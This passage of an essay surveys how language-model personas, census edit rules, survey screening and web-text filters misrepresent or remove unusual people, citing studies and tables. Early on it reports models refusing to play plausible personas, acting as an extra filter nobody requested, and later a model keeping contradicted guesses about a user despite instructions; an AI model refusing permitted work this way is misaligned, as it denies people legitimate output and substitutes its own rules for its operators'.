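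The attributes that a model does include can dominate the portrait. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas written by three models with texts by human authors, and found that the models emphasised race too much and overused culturally coded language. This exaggeration occurs within a single portrait, where the persona's race is correct but leaves too little room for the person's other traits.

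Models sometimes refuse to play a persona. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, one model refused to introduce a neurotic, disagreeable accountant because such emotional volatility might not fit a stable accounting career. The researchers had deliberately kept such profiles, and they interpret the refusal as a stereotype about who does which job. The model also had a better reason to refuse, since the accountant in the profile had no education. Accountants with no education are much rarer than bad-tempered ones, yet the human annotators had accepted the profile.

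The refusal acts as an extra plausibility filter that the developers didn't ask for, but one example doesn't show how often models reject personas at this stage. HER-32B also excluded some unusual people for a reason unrelated to plausibility. It refused to play some personas with an intellectual disability, citing rules against demeaning portrayals of vulnerable groups.

### When a group label predicts too little or too much

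Stereotyping doesn't explain all of the sameness. Xiao and colleagues gave the personas 131 moral dilemmas, each a dispute described by someone involved, and asked who was in the wrong. Political ideology explained only 0.2% to 0.5% of the variation in each model's answers. With four political labels and 1,144 personas, randomly assigned labels would explain about 0.26%, so the models' answers barely depended on politics.

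Many of the answers were still very uniform. Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. This resembles the last row of the invented example above, where everyone is near the middle whatever their group. The prompt may have encouraged the uniformity by telling the model to judge as an impartial observer. Politics may also matter little to how real people judge such disputes, and there were no human answers to compare with the model's.

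Questions about public policy give a very different result. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) used 52 questions to compare 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They measured how strongly opinions correlate, partly by calculating how much of the variation in answers a single scale could explain. If every pair of the 52 answers had a correlation of 0.1, the best single scale would explain about 12% of the variation; at 0.3, about 31%.

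The opinions of the models' personas were substantially more tightly linked than those of the real respondents. When Barrie and Cerina accounted for the demographic traits in the persona descriptions, the links weakened far more for the models than for people. The personas' opinions were linked largely because the same traits drove all of them, which is stereotyping. The models also overemphasised the main dimension of opinion and missed secondary ones. Voters whose views don't fit the main left–right divide are therefore rarer among the personas than among real Americans.

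*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measured the size of such distortions. The researchers gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents, and had the models answer as those people. The table shows the results for a survey with 14 questions on topics such as climate policy, taxes and veterans' care. Each figure is the value for the simulated answers divided by the value for real people, so 1 would be a perfect match.

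| Model | Correlation between unrelated issues | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

These figures show all three faults. The wide gap between parties is exaggeration, the narrow spread within them is flattening, and together they produce the stereotyping in the last column. Qwen's stereotyping comes mostly from exaggeration, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerates and flattens a good deal. GPT-6.1-Sol is the most capable of the three models and did worst on every measure, so more capable models don't necessarily portray people more accurately. However, GPT-6.1-Sol gave all of a persona's answers in a single response, which could itself have made the answers more consistent.

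The obvious remedies mostly add noise. Bang and colleagues raised the temperature, told the models that real people hold mixed views, and gave the personas life stories. Opinions on unrelated issues became less correlated, mainly because each persona answered more randomly. When Qwen's personas took the survey twice, they were only 33% to 59% as consistent as people who retook it ten days later. Personas whose answers change at random make the totals look more varied, but they don't represent real voters with unexpected opinions, who usually still hold those opinions a week later.

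Their own method instead gives each persona lasting differences, such as being more conservative than its party on taxes. Personas with little interest in politics get more of these differences, which matches what political scientists have found among real voters. With Qwen, this reduced the correlation between unrelated issues to 1.10 times the human level, and the personas were 95% as consistent as humans. However, the method draws the differences at random, without using any individual's survey answers. It can produce a realistic number of unconventional voters, but their combinations of views may not match those of real people.

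### Personas with an unexpected opinion

The models in those surveys had to predict each persona's opinions. In an earlier experiment, described in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) gave models personas that paired a group with a stance, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. They call a persona incongruous if belonging to the group makes a person less likely to take the stance, according to Pew Research Center surveys.

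Incongruous combinations of traits can be common. Liu and colleagues took the ten beliefs most strongly associated with each political side and found that 44.5% of liberals and conservatives held at least one belief from the other side's list. A filter that required a persona's politics to be fully consistent could therefore reject a large share of real people.

The researchers tested seven models on 60 stances about politics, race and gender, and generated 50 statements for each persona. GPT-4 then classified each statement as supporting the assigned stance or its opposite. Its labels closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200.

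| Topic | Congruous personas: statements with the assigned stance | Incongruous personas: statements with the assigned stance |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average difference was 9.7 percentage points. On politics, stereotyping sometimes overrode the prompt's explicit instruction. About a quarter of the statements for incongruous personas supported the opposite of the assigned stance, often the view typical of the group. GPT-3.5, which followed the assigned stances best, still had a gap of 16.5 points on politics but none on gender.

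On the other measures, statements for incongruous personas exaggerated the group's characteristics less, scoring 0.114 against 0.146, but were slightly less varied. Liu and colleagues calculated these scores only from statements that took the assigned stance, so the exaggeration score leaves out the worst cases, in which the model replaced the persona's opinion with the group's.

All seven models are now obsolete, and current ones are much better at following instructions. Predicting an unexpected opinion that the prompt doesn't state is harder. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) tried to train small models to do this in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*. They wrote backstories for Pew survey respondents and had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predict each person's answers to further questions. Their training first moves the model's internal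 representation of a persona towards that person's true answer and away from the wrong ones, then teaches the model to express the answer in words.

After training, the three models' average accuracy across seven topics rose from 27–29% to 38–41% on people who weren't in the training data. All three had scored exactly 13.8% on politics before training, which would happen if they chose the same options regardless of who they were playing. Llama 3.1 8B reached 48.4% on politics afterwards. These averages combine typical and atypical answers, so they don't show how much of the gain came from people with unexpected views.

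The trained model also exaggerated more than a conventionally fine-tuned one. In a separate test on short, mostly conventional profiles, Chu and colleagues' method scored 0.862 for stereotype amplification, compared with 0.725 for ordinary fine-tuning. Their method also produced more distinct personas and more varied text, but a model can make a persona more distinct by caricaturing it.

### What models fill in

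Most profiles leave a lot out, and a model that writes about the person has to supply the rest. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models invented people using only personality-test answers, and most of those people had jobs that require a good education, such as finance, engineering or research. The guesses don't always favour the majority. GPT-4o made 29% of its people non-binary, far more than in any national population. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), bias grew as models wrote more of each persona's details, and one type of persona produced a Democratic sweep in a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, which the Democrats lost.

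Chatbots that remember their users make similar guesses about the people they talk to. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested this in *The Personalization Mirage* with 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. A third were stereotypical, a third counter-stereotypical (unlike what people commonly expect of someone in their job or group) and a third neutral. One counter-stereotypical user was a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights.

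Twelve models received three facts about each user and then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. An LLM judge extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the responses and checked each against the three facts. On average, 41.6% of a model's claims lacked adequate support. The judge classified 10.5% of all claims as stereotypes, meaning guesses based on the user's job or group, and 31.1% as fabrications with no basis. Descriptions of the user's home had the highest rate of unsupported claims, at 57.8%, compared with 27.0% for gift ideas.

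Counter-stereotypical users did better than the others on this measure.

| Users | Stereotyped claims | Fabricated claims | Total unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

All 12 models made fewer unsupported claims about counter-stereotypical users than about stereotypical ones. Unexpected facts may make a model rely less on stereotypes, or they may give it more to write about. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the three facts differed from user to user. Either way, including unusual details in a profile seems to reduce unsupported claims, which is a reason to keep those details.

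An unsupported claim can still be true, however. If a model guesses that a software engineer lives in a modern, minimalist flat, the judge counts the claim as unsupported even if it is correct. Guesses based on what is usual should be right more often for typical users. Suppose a model makes 100 claims about each of two users, with 45 unsupported for the typical user and 37 for the unusual one. If a third of the typical user's unsupported claims are false and two-thirds of the unusual user's are, the typical user has 15 false claims and the unusual user has about 25. Sun and colleagues had the judge check claims against the full profiles, but they don't report errors separately for typical and unusual users.

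Models may also keep false guesses about a user. In a small pilot with two users and eight rounds of conversation, the models updated a stored description of the user after each message. GPT-5.5 stored an average of 125 guesses by the end. The models were prompted to remove any entry that a new message contradicted, but Sun and colleagues found no case of a model doing so. GPT-5.5 recorded one user as having an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept that entry even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

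## Cleaning survey, census and other records of real people

When a statistical office cleans its records, each change overwrites an answer that somebody gave. Researchers can sometimes check a suspicious answer against another document about the same person.

### How a program repairs a record

A statistical office writes edit rules that each forbid a combination of answers. A program finds the records that break a rule and selects the fewest fields that must change for each record to pass. It then fills those fields with new values, often copied from a similar respondent. Ivan Fellegi and Tim Holt set out this method in *A Systematic Approach to Automatic Edit and Imputation* (1976). Forty years later, most automatic editing in official statistics was still based on it, according to *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* (2016).

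Suppose a census has two rules. Anyone under 16 must be "never married", and the spouse of the householder (the person who owns or rents the home) must be "married". A 15-year-old girl reports that she is married and is the householder's wife, which breaks the first rule. The program could fix this by changing her marital status to "never married", but then her record would break the second rule.

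Fellegi and Holt solved this by working out in advance which further rules follow from the written ones. Here, the two rules together imply that a householder's spouse can't be under 16.

| Rule | Fields involved | The girl's record |
|---|---|---|
| Under 16 means never married | Age, marital status | Fails |
| A householder's spouse is married | Relationship, marital status | Passes |
| A householder's spouse is at least 16 (implied) | Age, relationship | Fails |

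The 15-year-old wife's record fails two rules, and age is the only field that appears in both, so changing her age is the only single change that fixes the record. The program deletes the 15 and might copy in the age of a married woman nearby, such as 34. The record then passes every rule, but the census now lists her as 34, and users of the data can't tell unless the office marks the change.

Changing as few fields as possible makes sense if errors are rare. If each field is wrong in one record in 100 and errors occur independently, a particular single error is about 100 times as likely as a particular pair of errors. But this calculation only compares possible errors with each other. It assumes that a record that breaks the rule must contain an error, even though some 15-year-olds in the United States really are married.

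Human editors don't always make the smallest change. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* describes systematic differences in the results when offices edited the same business surveys by hand and by computer. For instance, an editor might swap a firm's costs and revenues because they seemed to be in each other's boxes. This changes two fields, while the program would look for a repair that changed one.

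An office can also use soft edits, which allow for exceptions. National Records of Scotland uses them to flag answers that are "plausible but rare", such as a retired person under 45, according to its *Edit and Imputation*. The office keeps these answers but avoids copying them into other people's records when it fills in missing data, because copying could add retired 40-year-olds who don't exist.

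### Same-sex spouses in the US census

For decades, US census rules treated a husband or wife of the same sex as the householder as a contradiction. Changing the householder's sex, the spouse's sex or the relationship between them would remove it. Each option changes only one field, so the fewest-fields principle doesn't favor any of them. The Census Bureau had to choose, and its choice varied over time. *Improving Measurement of Same-sex Couples* (Lofquist and Lewis, 2015) describes the procedure up to 2013.

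| Census or survey | What usually happened to a reported same-sex spouse |
|---|---|
| 1990 Census | The bureau changed the partner's sex, which made a different-sex married couple |
| 2000 Census | The bureau changed "spouse" to "unmarried partner" |
| American Community Survey, 2005–2012 | As in 2000 |
| 2010 Census | As in 2000 in the public-use data, though the bureau also published a count of reported spouses |
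| American Community Survey, from 2013 | The bureau kept the couple as married |

Accounts of the 1990 procedure differ slightly. In *Census Scandal*, Census Bureau official Gregory Spencer told Evans that "we simply changed the partner's sex". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Technical Note on Same-Sex Unmarried Partner Data* describes a statistical procedure that drew a replacement answer from people living nearby. This procedure could also turn a same-sex spouse into an unmarried partner or a sibling. If the two were at least 15 years apart in age, one could become the other's parent.

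The bureau had several reasons for changing the relationship instead in 2000. The Defense of Marriage Act of 1996 prevented federal agencies from recognising same-sex marriages, so the bureau couldn't keep "spouse". The short census form no longer asked about marital status, so the 1990 procedure would have produced too many siblings, parents and children. The bureau also thought that people who marked "spouse" had probably meant to report a close relationship. According to *Counting Same-sex Couples* (O'Connell and Lofquist, 2009), staff had found that sex was one of the most reliably answered questions, so they preferred not to change those answers.

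Of the 594,000 same-sex couples in the published results of the 2000 US census, 253,000 (43%) had originally reported being spouses, and the Census Bureau recoded them as unmarried partners. Researchers who used the public files couldn't tell which couples had been recoded, because the bureau classed the change as a consistency edit and didn't flag it.

No state married same-sex couples in 2000, so the edit overrode couples' descriptions of themselves but did not misstate their legal status. Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples in May 2004. For the next several years, a legally married same-sex couple there could answer the American Community Survey accurately and still appear in its data as unmarried. Their record failed the rule because of how a federal law defined marriage, so a better statistical model would not have helped.

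### When most of the unusual records were errors

Rare groups in a census can also be largely fictitious. The 1950 US census listed a surprising number of widowed teenage boys, with more aged 14 than aged 19, although the number of real widowers should rise with age. In *The Case of the Indians and the Teen-Age Widows* (1962), Ansley Coale and Frederick Stephan traced these records to punched cards on which an operator had started one column too far to the right. The machine then read some digits as answers to the wrong questions, which turned older people into teenage widowers.

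The same thing happened to same-sex couples on a much larger scale. If one partner in a married different-sex couple ticks the wrong box for sex, the form shows two married men or two married women. *The Measurement of Same-Sex Unmarried Partner Couples in the 2000 U.S. Census* (Black, Gates and colleagues, 2007) estimated that over 40% of the same-sex couples in the 2000 results were probably different-sex couples with this mistake on their forms.

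The evidence was the share of couples with children at home. Different-sex couples are much more likely to have them, so a sample of same-sex couples with unexpectedly many children probably contains different-sex couples. Black and colleagues compared the census with the Current Population Survey, in which the computer prompts interviewers to check the answers when two people of the same sex are reported as married. They also looked separately at the census couples whose marital status the bureau hadn't changed, most of whom had originally called themselves unmarried partners.

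| Source | Male couples with children | Female couples with children |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey, 2000 | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| 2000 Census, all same-sex couples | 23.2% | 35.4% |
| 2000 Census, marital status unchanged | 8.3% | 20.2% |

Taken at face value, the full census data showed nearly a quarter of male couples raising children, more than twice the share in the other two rows. The comparison is imperfect because the survey had only 108 male and 100 female couples. Manning and Payne also report that until 2010 the survey recoded same-sex spouses as different-sex spouses, so its same-sex couples were all unmarried partners, who may really have fewer children.

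Black and colleagues therefore looked directly at the couples whose marital status the bureau had changed. From the partners' ages, education and ethnicity, they predicted how many would have children if all of them were married different-sex couples, and how many if all were same-sex couples. The observed share should be a mixture of the two:

observed share = m × (share if different-sex) + (1 − m) × (share if same-sex)

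where m is the proportion of different-sex couples. For the female couples, the observed share was 52%, and the two predictions were 55% and 22%. This gives m = (52 − 22) / (55 − 22), or about 91%. For the male couples, the figures were 41%, 47% and 11%, which gives about 83%.

If those proportions applied to all 253,000 couples who reported being spouses in 2000, very roughly 23,000 to 42,000 were genuine same-sex couples. The 1990 procedure would have corrected the large majority of the 253,000 records properly, but it would also have rewritten every genuine same-sex couple among them as a man and a woman. Black and colleagues think it probably led to an undercount of gay and lesbian couples in 1990. But it left researchers with a much cleaner sample of the remaining couples, because only errors by unmarried different-sex couples could contaminate it, and married different-sex couples were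 20 times as numerous as unmarried ones.

The bureau could have interpreted the results of its 1998 census rehearsal in Sacramento and in and around Columbia, South Carolina, differently. In *Unbinding the Ties*, Fields and Clark (1999) reported that roughly half of the same-sex couples in the rehearsal who called themselves married had children at home, compared with 8% to 22% of those who called themselves unmarried partners. They concluded that the planned edit would merge two different kinds of same-sex couple.

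The counts also fit a simpler explanation, which is that some married different-sex couples ticked the wrong box for one partner's sex. Same-sex couples made up 0.72% of all couples reported as married in Sacramento and 0.77% in South Carolina. Among unmarried partners, the share was 11.4% in Sacramento and only 4.3% in South Carolina. The share of real same-sex couples should vary between two such different places, but people probably tick the wrong box at about the same rate everywhere.

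Errors by a small share of a large majority can also inflate the counts of other rare groups. Black and colleagues cite an earlier check on the 1990 census, which found that only 45% of the women recorded as having a professional degree, such as one in law or medicine, actually had one. Kreider and Lofquist (2015), in *Matching survey data with administrative records*, calculate that if one in 1,000 older widowed people mistakenly gave an age under 30, they would add about 15,000 people to the 49,000 young widows and widowers that the American Community Survey counted in 2012.

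### Checking the couples against names and Social Security records

By 2010 the Census Bureau had a way to estimate the errors from the forms themselves. Staff calculated how often people with each first name in each state reported being male. If at least 95% of the people with a name were one sex and the form recorded the other, they treated the form as wrong. *Same-sex Couple Household Statistics from the 2010 Census* (O'Connell and Feliz, 2011) reports that 9,351 (29%) of the 31,763 male couples recorded in Texas included at least one partner whose name conflicted with his recorded sex in this way.

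The method cut the national count of same-sex couples from 901,997 to 646,464, removing 7% of the unmarried partners and 62% of the spouses. It also resolved a puzzle in the original results, which had shown unusually many same-sex spouses in a band of states from Georgia to New Mexico, all of which prohibited same-sex marriage.

The layout of the form caused many of these errors. On forms that householders posted back, about 3 in 1,000 different-sex couples were wrongly recorded as same-sex. On the forms that census workers filled in for households that hadn't replied, which had a different layout, the rate was about 10 in 1,000. The American Community Survey had already shown how much layout mattered. After the bureau changed that survey's form and data processing, its count of same-sex spouses fell from 341,000 in 2007 to about 150,000 in 2008.

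Names are imperfect evidence of sex, however. O'Connell and Feliz chose the 95% threshold to protect people called Morgan, Kelly or Jean, but it does not protect a man if 97% of the people with his name are women. If he lives with a male partner, the method counts them as a man and a woman. Such men are few, and some of the 3% recorded as men are marking errors, since the bureau built the list of names from census forms.

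Kreider and Lofquist used a better check, matching couples in the 2010 census to Social Security records, which list each person's sex. Of the 306,587 matched couples who had reported a same-sex marriage, 73% were different-sex according to Social Security. In the American Community Survey for the same year, the figure was 57%. For couples who had reported being same-sex and unmarried, the figure was 7% in both the census and the survey.

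These results are strong evidence that most of the reported same-sex marriages were errors. They also mean that about 83,000 couples in the census (27%) appeared as same-sex in both sources. A filter that rejected every same-sex marriage in the 2010 data would have been right nearly three times out of four, but it would have wrongly rejected all 83,000 of those couples.

Social Security records also contain mistakes, and some people live as a sex that differs from the one on file, as Kreider and Lofquist note. They doubt that sex changes explain many of the mismatches, because only 1.2% of the reported same-sex married couples in the census included someone whose Social Security record had ever changed, about the same share as for other couples. That figure misses transgender people who never updated their records, whose correct census answers would count as errors in this comparison.

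The errors were also more common in some groups than in others. In the 2000 census, the couples whose marital status the bureau had changed were more likely to be elderly, immigrant, Asian or Hispanic, or to not speak English at home. Black and colleagues suggest that poor eyesight and unfamiliarity with English could cause mistakes. A model trained to spot errors could learn from such data that a record of an elderly immigrant same-sex couple is very probably a mistake. It would usually be right, but the few real couples who fit that description would be the most likely to disappear from the data.

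In 2019 the American Community Survey introduced separate boxes for same-sex and opposite-sex spouses. Its electronic versions ask respondents to confirm answers that conflict, and the survey uses first names only when a conflict remains. Walker, Kreider and Taylor (2022), in *Implementation of the Revised Relationship to Householder Item*, used names to estimate the remaining errors. The share of same-sex married couples with a suspicious combination of name and sex fell from 44.0% in 2013 to 19.2% in 2018 and 3.2% in 2019. Much of the improvement came before the 2019 change, probably because more people were answering online.

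A new question can introduce its own errors. The bureau tried the separate boxes in the 2013 American Housing Survey. *Measuring Same-Sex Couples* (2015) attributed the conflicts in that survey more to wrong answers about the relationship than about sex, so the bureau's earlier view that sex was the more reliable answer held there. A program that always corrected the sex would have changed the wrong field in most of those records.

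### Teenagers who answer as a joke

Some people give false survey answers on purpose. According to the education blog Curmudgucation (2014), 253 teenagers in a US survey reported having an artificial limb, but follow-up research found that 251 of them did not have one. A student interviewed in MPR News' *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens* (2014) described classmates who joked while taking an anonymous school survey and later admitted to making answers up.

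Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, defines mischievous responders as young people who give extreme and potentially untruthful answers to several questions. The method screens for teenagers who give many rare answers rather than just one, on the reasoning that a joker who claims to be blind will often make other unusual claims.

Robinson-Cimpian found that among the teenagers with the most extreme answers, 80% said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning, 76% said they were transgender and 75% reported a physical disability, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. Among those with more moderate answers, 1% said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning and 2% reported a disability. Every group difference he estimated was "extremely sensitive" to whether these possible jokers were included. These respondents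 cause the most trouble when researchers study a small group, according to Education Week (2014).

An invented example shows how much joke answers can distort a result. Suppose 200 gay students and 9,700 others answer a survey truthfully, and 20% of the gay students and 10% of the others have been bullied by text message. Another 100 students claim, as a joke, to be both gay and bullied. The survey now has 300 students recorded as gay, 140 of whom (47%) report bullying, so the gap between the groups appears to be 37 percentage points instead of 10.

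Now suppose the researchers remove everyone with many rare answers. This removes all 100 jokers, but also 20 gay students who told the truth, all of whom had been bullied. Of the remaining 180 gay students, 20 (11%) report bullying, and the gap almost vanishes. Although the filter removed five jokers for every truthful student, its estimate is still about as misleading for anyone deciding whether gay students need help.

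Students like these may well be telling the truth, because rare experiences often go together. A disabled gay teenager may be bullied more, miss more school and feel worse, and so give several uncommon answers for one reason. Treating each rare answer as separate evidence that a student answered falsely overstates the case for removal. The very low rates among moderate responders also don't prove that the removed answers were false, since removing people with many rare answers leaves fewer people who gave any particular one.

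Adults give bogus answers too, especially in opt-in polls, which recruit volunteers online, often for small rewards. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported that 12% of such volunteers under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Hardly any Americans have one, so the question identifies careless or dishonest respondents while wrongly flagging almost no truthful ones. A question about artificial limbs is riskier as a screen, because it would have wrongly flagged both of the teenagers in the earlier survey who really had one.

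### Automatic cleaning of tables

Companies that train prediction models rarely contact anyone to confirm an answer. They often run general-purpose programs that find missing values and outliers (values far from the rest) and replace them automatically. A common rule flags any value that falls outside the middle half of the values by more than 1.5 times the width of that half. In UCI Adult, the census benchmark that Slokom and colleagues used, the middle half of the people work 40 to 45 hours a week. The width is five hours, so the rule flags everyone who works less than 32.5 hours or more than 52.5. Ordinary part-time workers are therefore treated as outliers, and a program that replaces outliers with the average would record them as working nearly full-time.

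In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Khan and colleagues (2023) ran common error detectors on five datasets to see whether they flagged some groups' records more than others. Missing values were sometimes more common among disadvantaged groups, but the flags were not generally related to sex, race or age. The researchers then trained and evaluated models more than 26,000 times on cleaned and uncleaned data. Cleaning usually made little difference to accuracy or fairness, but when it did affect fairness, it was more likely to worsen it than improve it.

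The study showed no general tendency to flag women or older people more, which is some reassurance about large groups. It is less informative about rare combinations, because a program could flag women and men equally often and still flag nearly every woman who works 70 hours a week. The flags also mark values that looked suspicious, whether or not they were wrong.

Language models can use more context than a fixed threshold can. Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025), in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, put errors into public datasets and had a language model clean them. The model could repair illogical values and outliers by using the other entries in the same row. It struggled with errors that show up only across many rows, such as a shift in the overall distribution.

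A model that reads one row at a time can't detect that a total is wrong, which is a serious weakness for the errors described above. A widowed 14-year-old boy is possible, and so was a married same-sex couple in Texas in 2010. Coale and Stephan found the false widowers because there were too many of them and their number fell with age. O'Connell and Feliz became suspicious when the census had far more same-sex couples than the annual survey.

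Bendinelli and colleagues judged the cleaning by how well a second model performed after training on the cleaned table. This measure suits a company that wants accurate predictions, but altering a few correct, rare values would barely affect it. A test for false rejections could instead use the 83,000 couples whose census forms and Social Security records agreed.

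## What filtering does to training data

A statistical office can sometimes check a census row against another record of the same person. Language models learn mostly from web pages whose authors nobody can identify, so developers rarely try to check who wrote them. They filter the pages to remove spam, pornography and text in the wrong language, which also changes whose writing a model learns from. Researchers have measured how this filtering affects large groups of people far more thoroughly than they have measured the effects of persona filters.

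### How developers choose web pages

Most pre-training datasets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A block list removes every page that contains a listed word. A language detector estimates the probability that a page is in the language the developer wants, such as English, and removes pages below a threshold. A quality classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles texts that the developer considers good.

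Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia articles, books and pages popular on the discussion site Reddit from a random sample of web pages. It scores a page as

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wⱼxⱼ)))

where xⱼ measures how much the page uses word or short phrase j, wⱼ is the weight that training gave to that phrase, and b is a constant. Phrases typical of the preferred texts have positive weights and raise the score. Whether the page is true doesn't enter the formula, and Gururangan and colleagues found that the scores didn't match factuality ratings of news sources.

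Other developers use perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Some developers filter web pages with a language model trained on preferred text, often Wikipedia. They keep pages with low perplexity, meaning that the model assigns their words high probability. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a filter keeps text similar to the model's training text and can remove minority dialects. Some developers instead prompt a language model to rate each page's quality, which is closer to how a persona filter works.

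All these methods test whether text resembles preferred text, not whether it is plausible. If a young widow who operates a crane wrote a blog, a filter might remove it for its spelling, dialect or subject, but not because her life seemed unlikely. The measurements below are therefore evidence about a related kind of filter, rather than about plausibility filters themselves.

These filters can remove most of the data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), three common filters each left between 28% and 50% of a pool of web text, and a standard combination left 13%. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes milder filtering for a collection of openly licensed text, in which a quality classifier with an extremely low threshold removed only the noisiest web pages. Outsiders often can't tell which approach a company took. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed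 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers hadn't released the scripts needed to reproduce their filtering.

### Whose pages the filters remove

The best-known measurement concerns C4, a dataset that Google researchers built from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They filtered it with a block list from a project to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared versions of C4 with and without the list, using a classifier trained on tweets to assign each page to a variety of English.

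The list removed 42% of the pages that the classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned. Only 31% of a sample of removed pages fell into groups that were largely sexual, and others concerned medicine, law or politics. Dodge and colleagues judged 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Many of these removals were therefore justified, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

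The dialect figures depend on a weak classifier. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language (their term for the dialect) to check some of the C4 pages that the same classifier had labelled as being in the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages that the classifier rated 50% to 60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those rated above 90%. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% is therefore a removal rate for pages with a certain vocabulary, only some of which are African American writing.

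Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on another web collection. Thirteen gave lower average scores to pages labelled African American Language than to those labelled White Mainstream English. Lower average scores don't necessarily mean that more pages would be removed, and the African American Language pages were about a third shorter, which can itself lower a quality score. The researchers used only pages with a classifier probability of at least 80%, the range in which the native speakers had rejected most of the C4 labels. In a cleaner comparison, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of everyday African American speech higher than song lyrics and tweets. Few such transcripts are online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

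Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, relied on website owners' descriptions of themselves instead of guessing who they were from their dialect. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' stated jobs and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. When set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, a copy of the GPT-3 classifier removed 33% of those by home inspectors, and a classifier trained on Wikipedia removed 20% of those by women who called themselves "momma". Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality models.

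One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of those pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but contained unfamiliar names. But a country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores, and a page's topic often mattered more than where its author lived.

Nearly all the filters kept more pages by individuals than by organisations, even on the same topic. Gururangan and colleagues found that words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score of a school newspaper's opinion piece by about five percentage points, which seems to conflict with this result. But they compared student articles with each other, while many of the organisations in *AboutMe* had short, repetitive product pages. An individual's diary may score higher than a shop's catalogue but lower than a formal essay.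 Gururangan and colleagues also found higher scores for newspapers from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

Filters can also have opposite effects. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how often seven filters removed text that named people with Wikidata entries. They separated Westerners from those they call post-colonial, meaning people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

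| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 block list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma dataset | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The block list removed women more often than men, while the quality classifiers removed men more often and had a much larger effect. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the block list alone, and 24.7% after the Reddit-based classifier alone. Among Western women, the word-list and toxicity filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, although that isn't one of the group's most common occupations in the data.

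*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, covers four pre-training filters and three guardrails, which are models that block harmful text while a chatbot is in use. It reports that the C4 block list flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged sentences about transgender people at a higher rate.

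The researchers calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they aren't overall removal rates. Suppose the filters flag 20 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 200 of 1,000 about another, and the block list removes 15 of the 20 and 100 of the 200. The block list's rate would be 75% for the first group and 50% for the second, even though it removes 1.5% of all sentences about the first group and 10% about the second. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. That sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure isn't a typical error rate.

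### Whether the missing text changes the model

None of these audits compared models trained with and without the removed pages. Dodge and colleagues reasonably expect models to perform poorly on text by and about the groups whose pages are removed, but a model might learn enough from the pages that remain.

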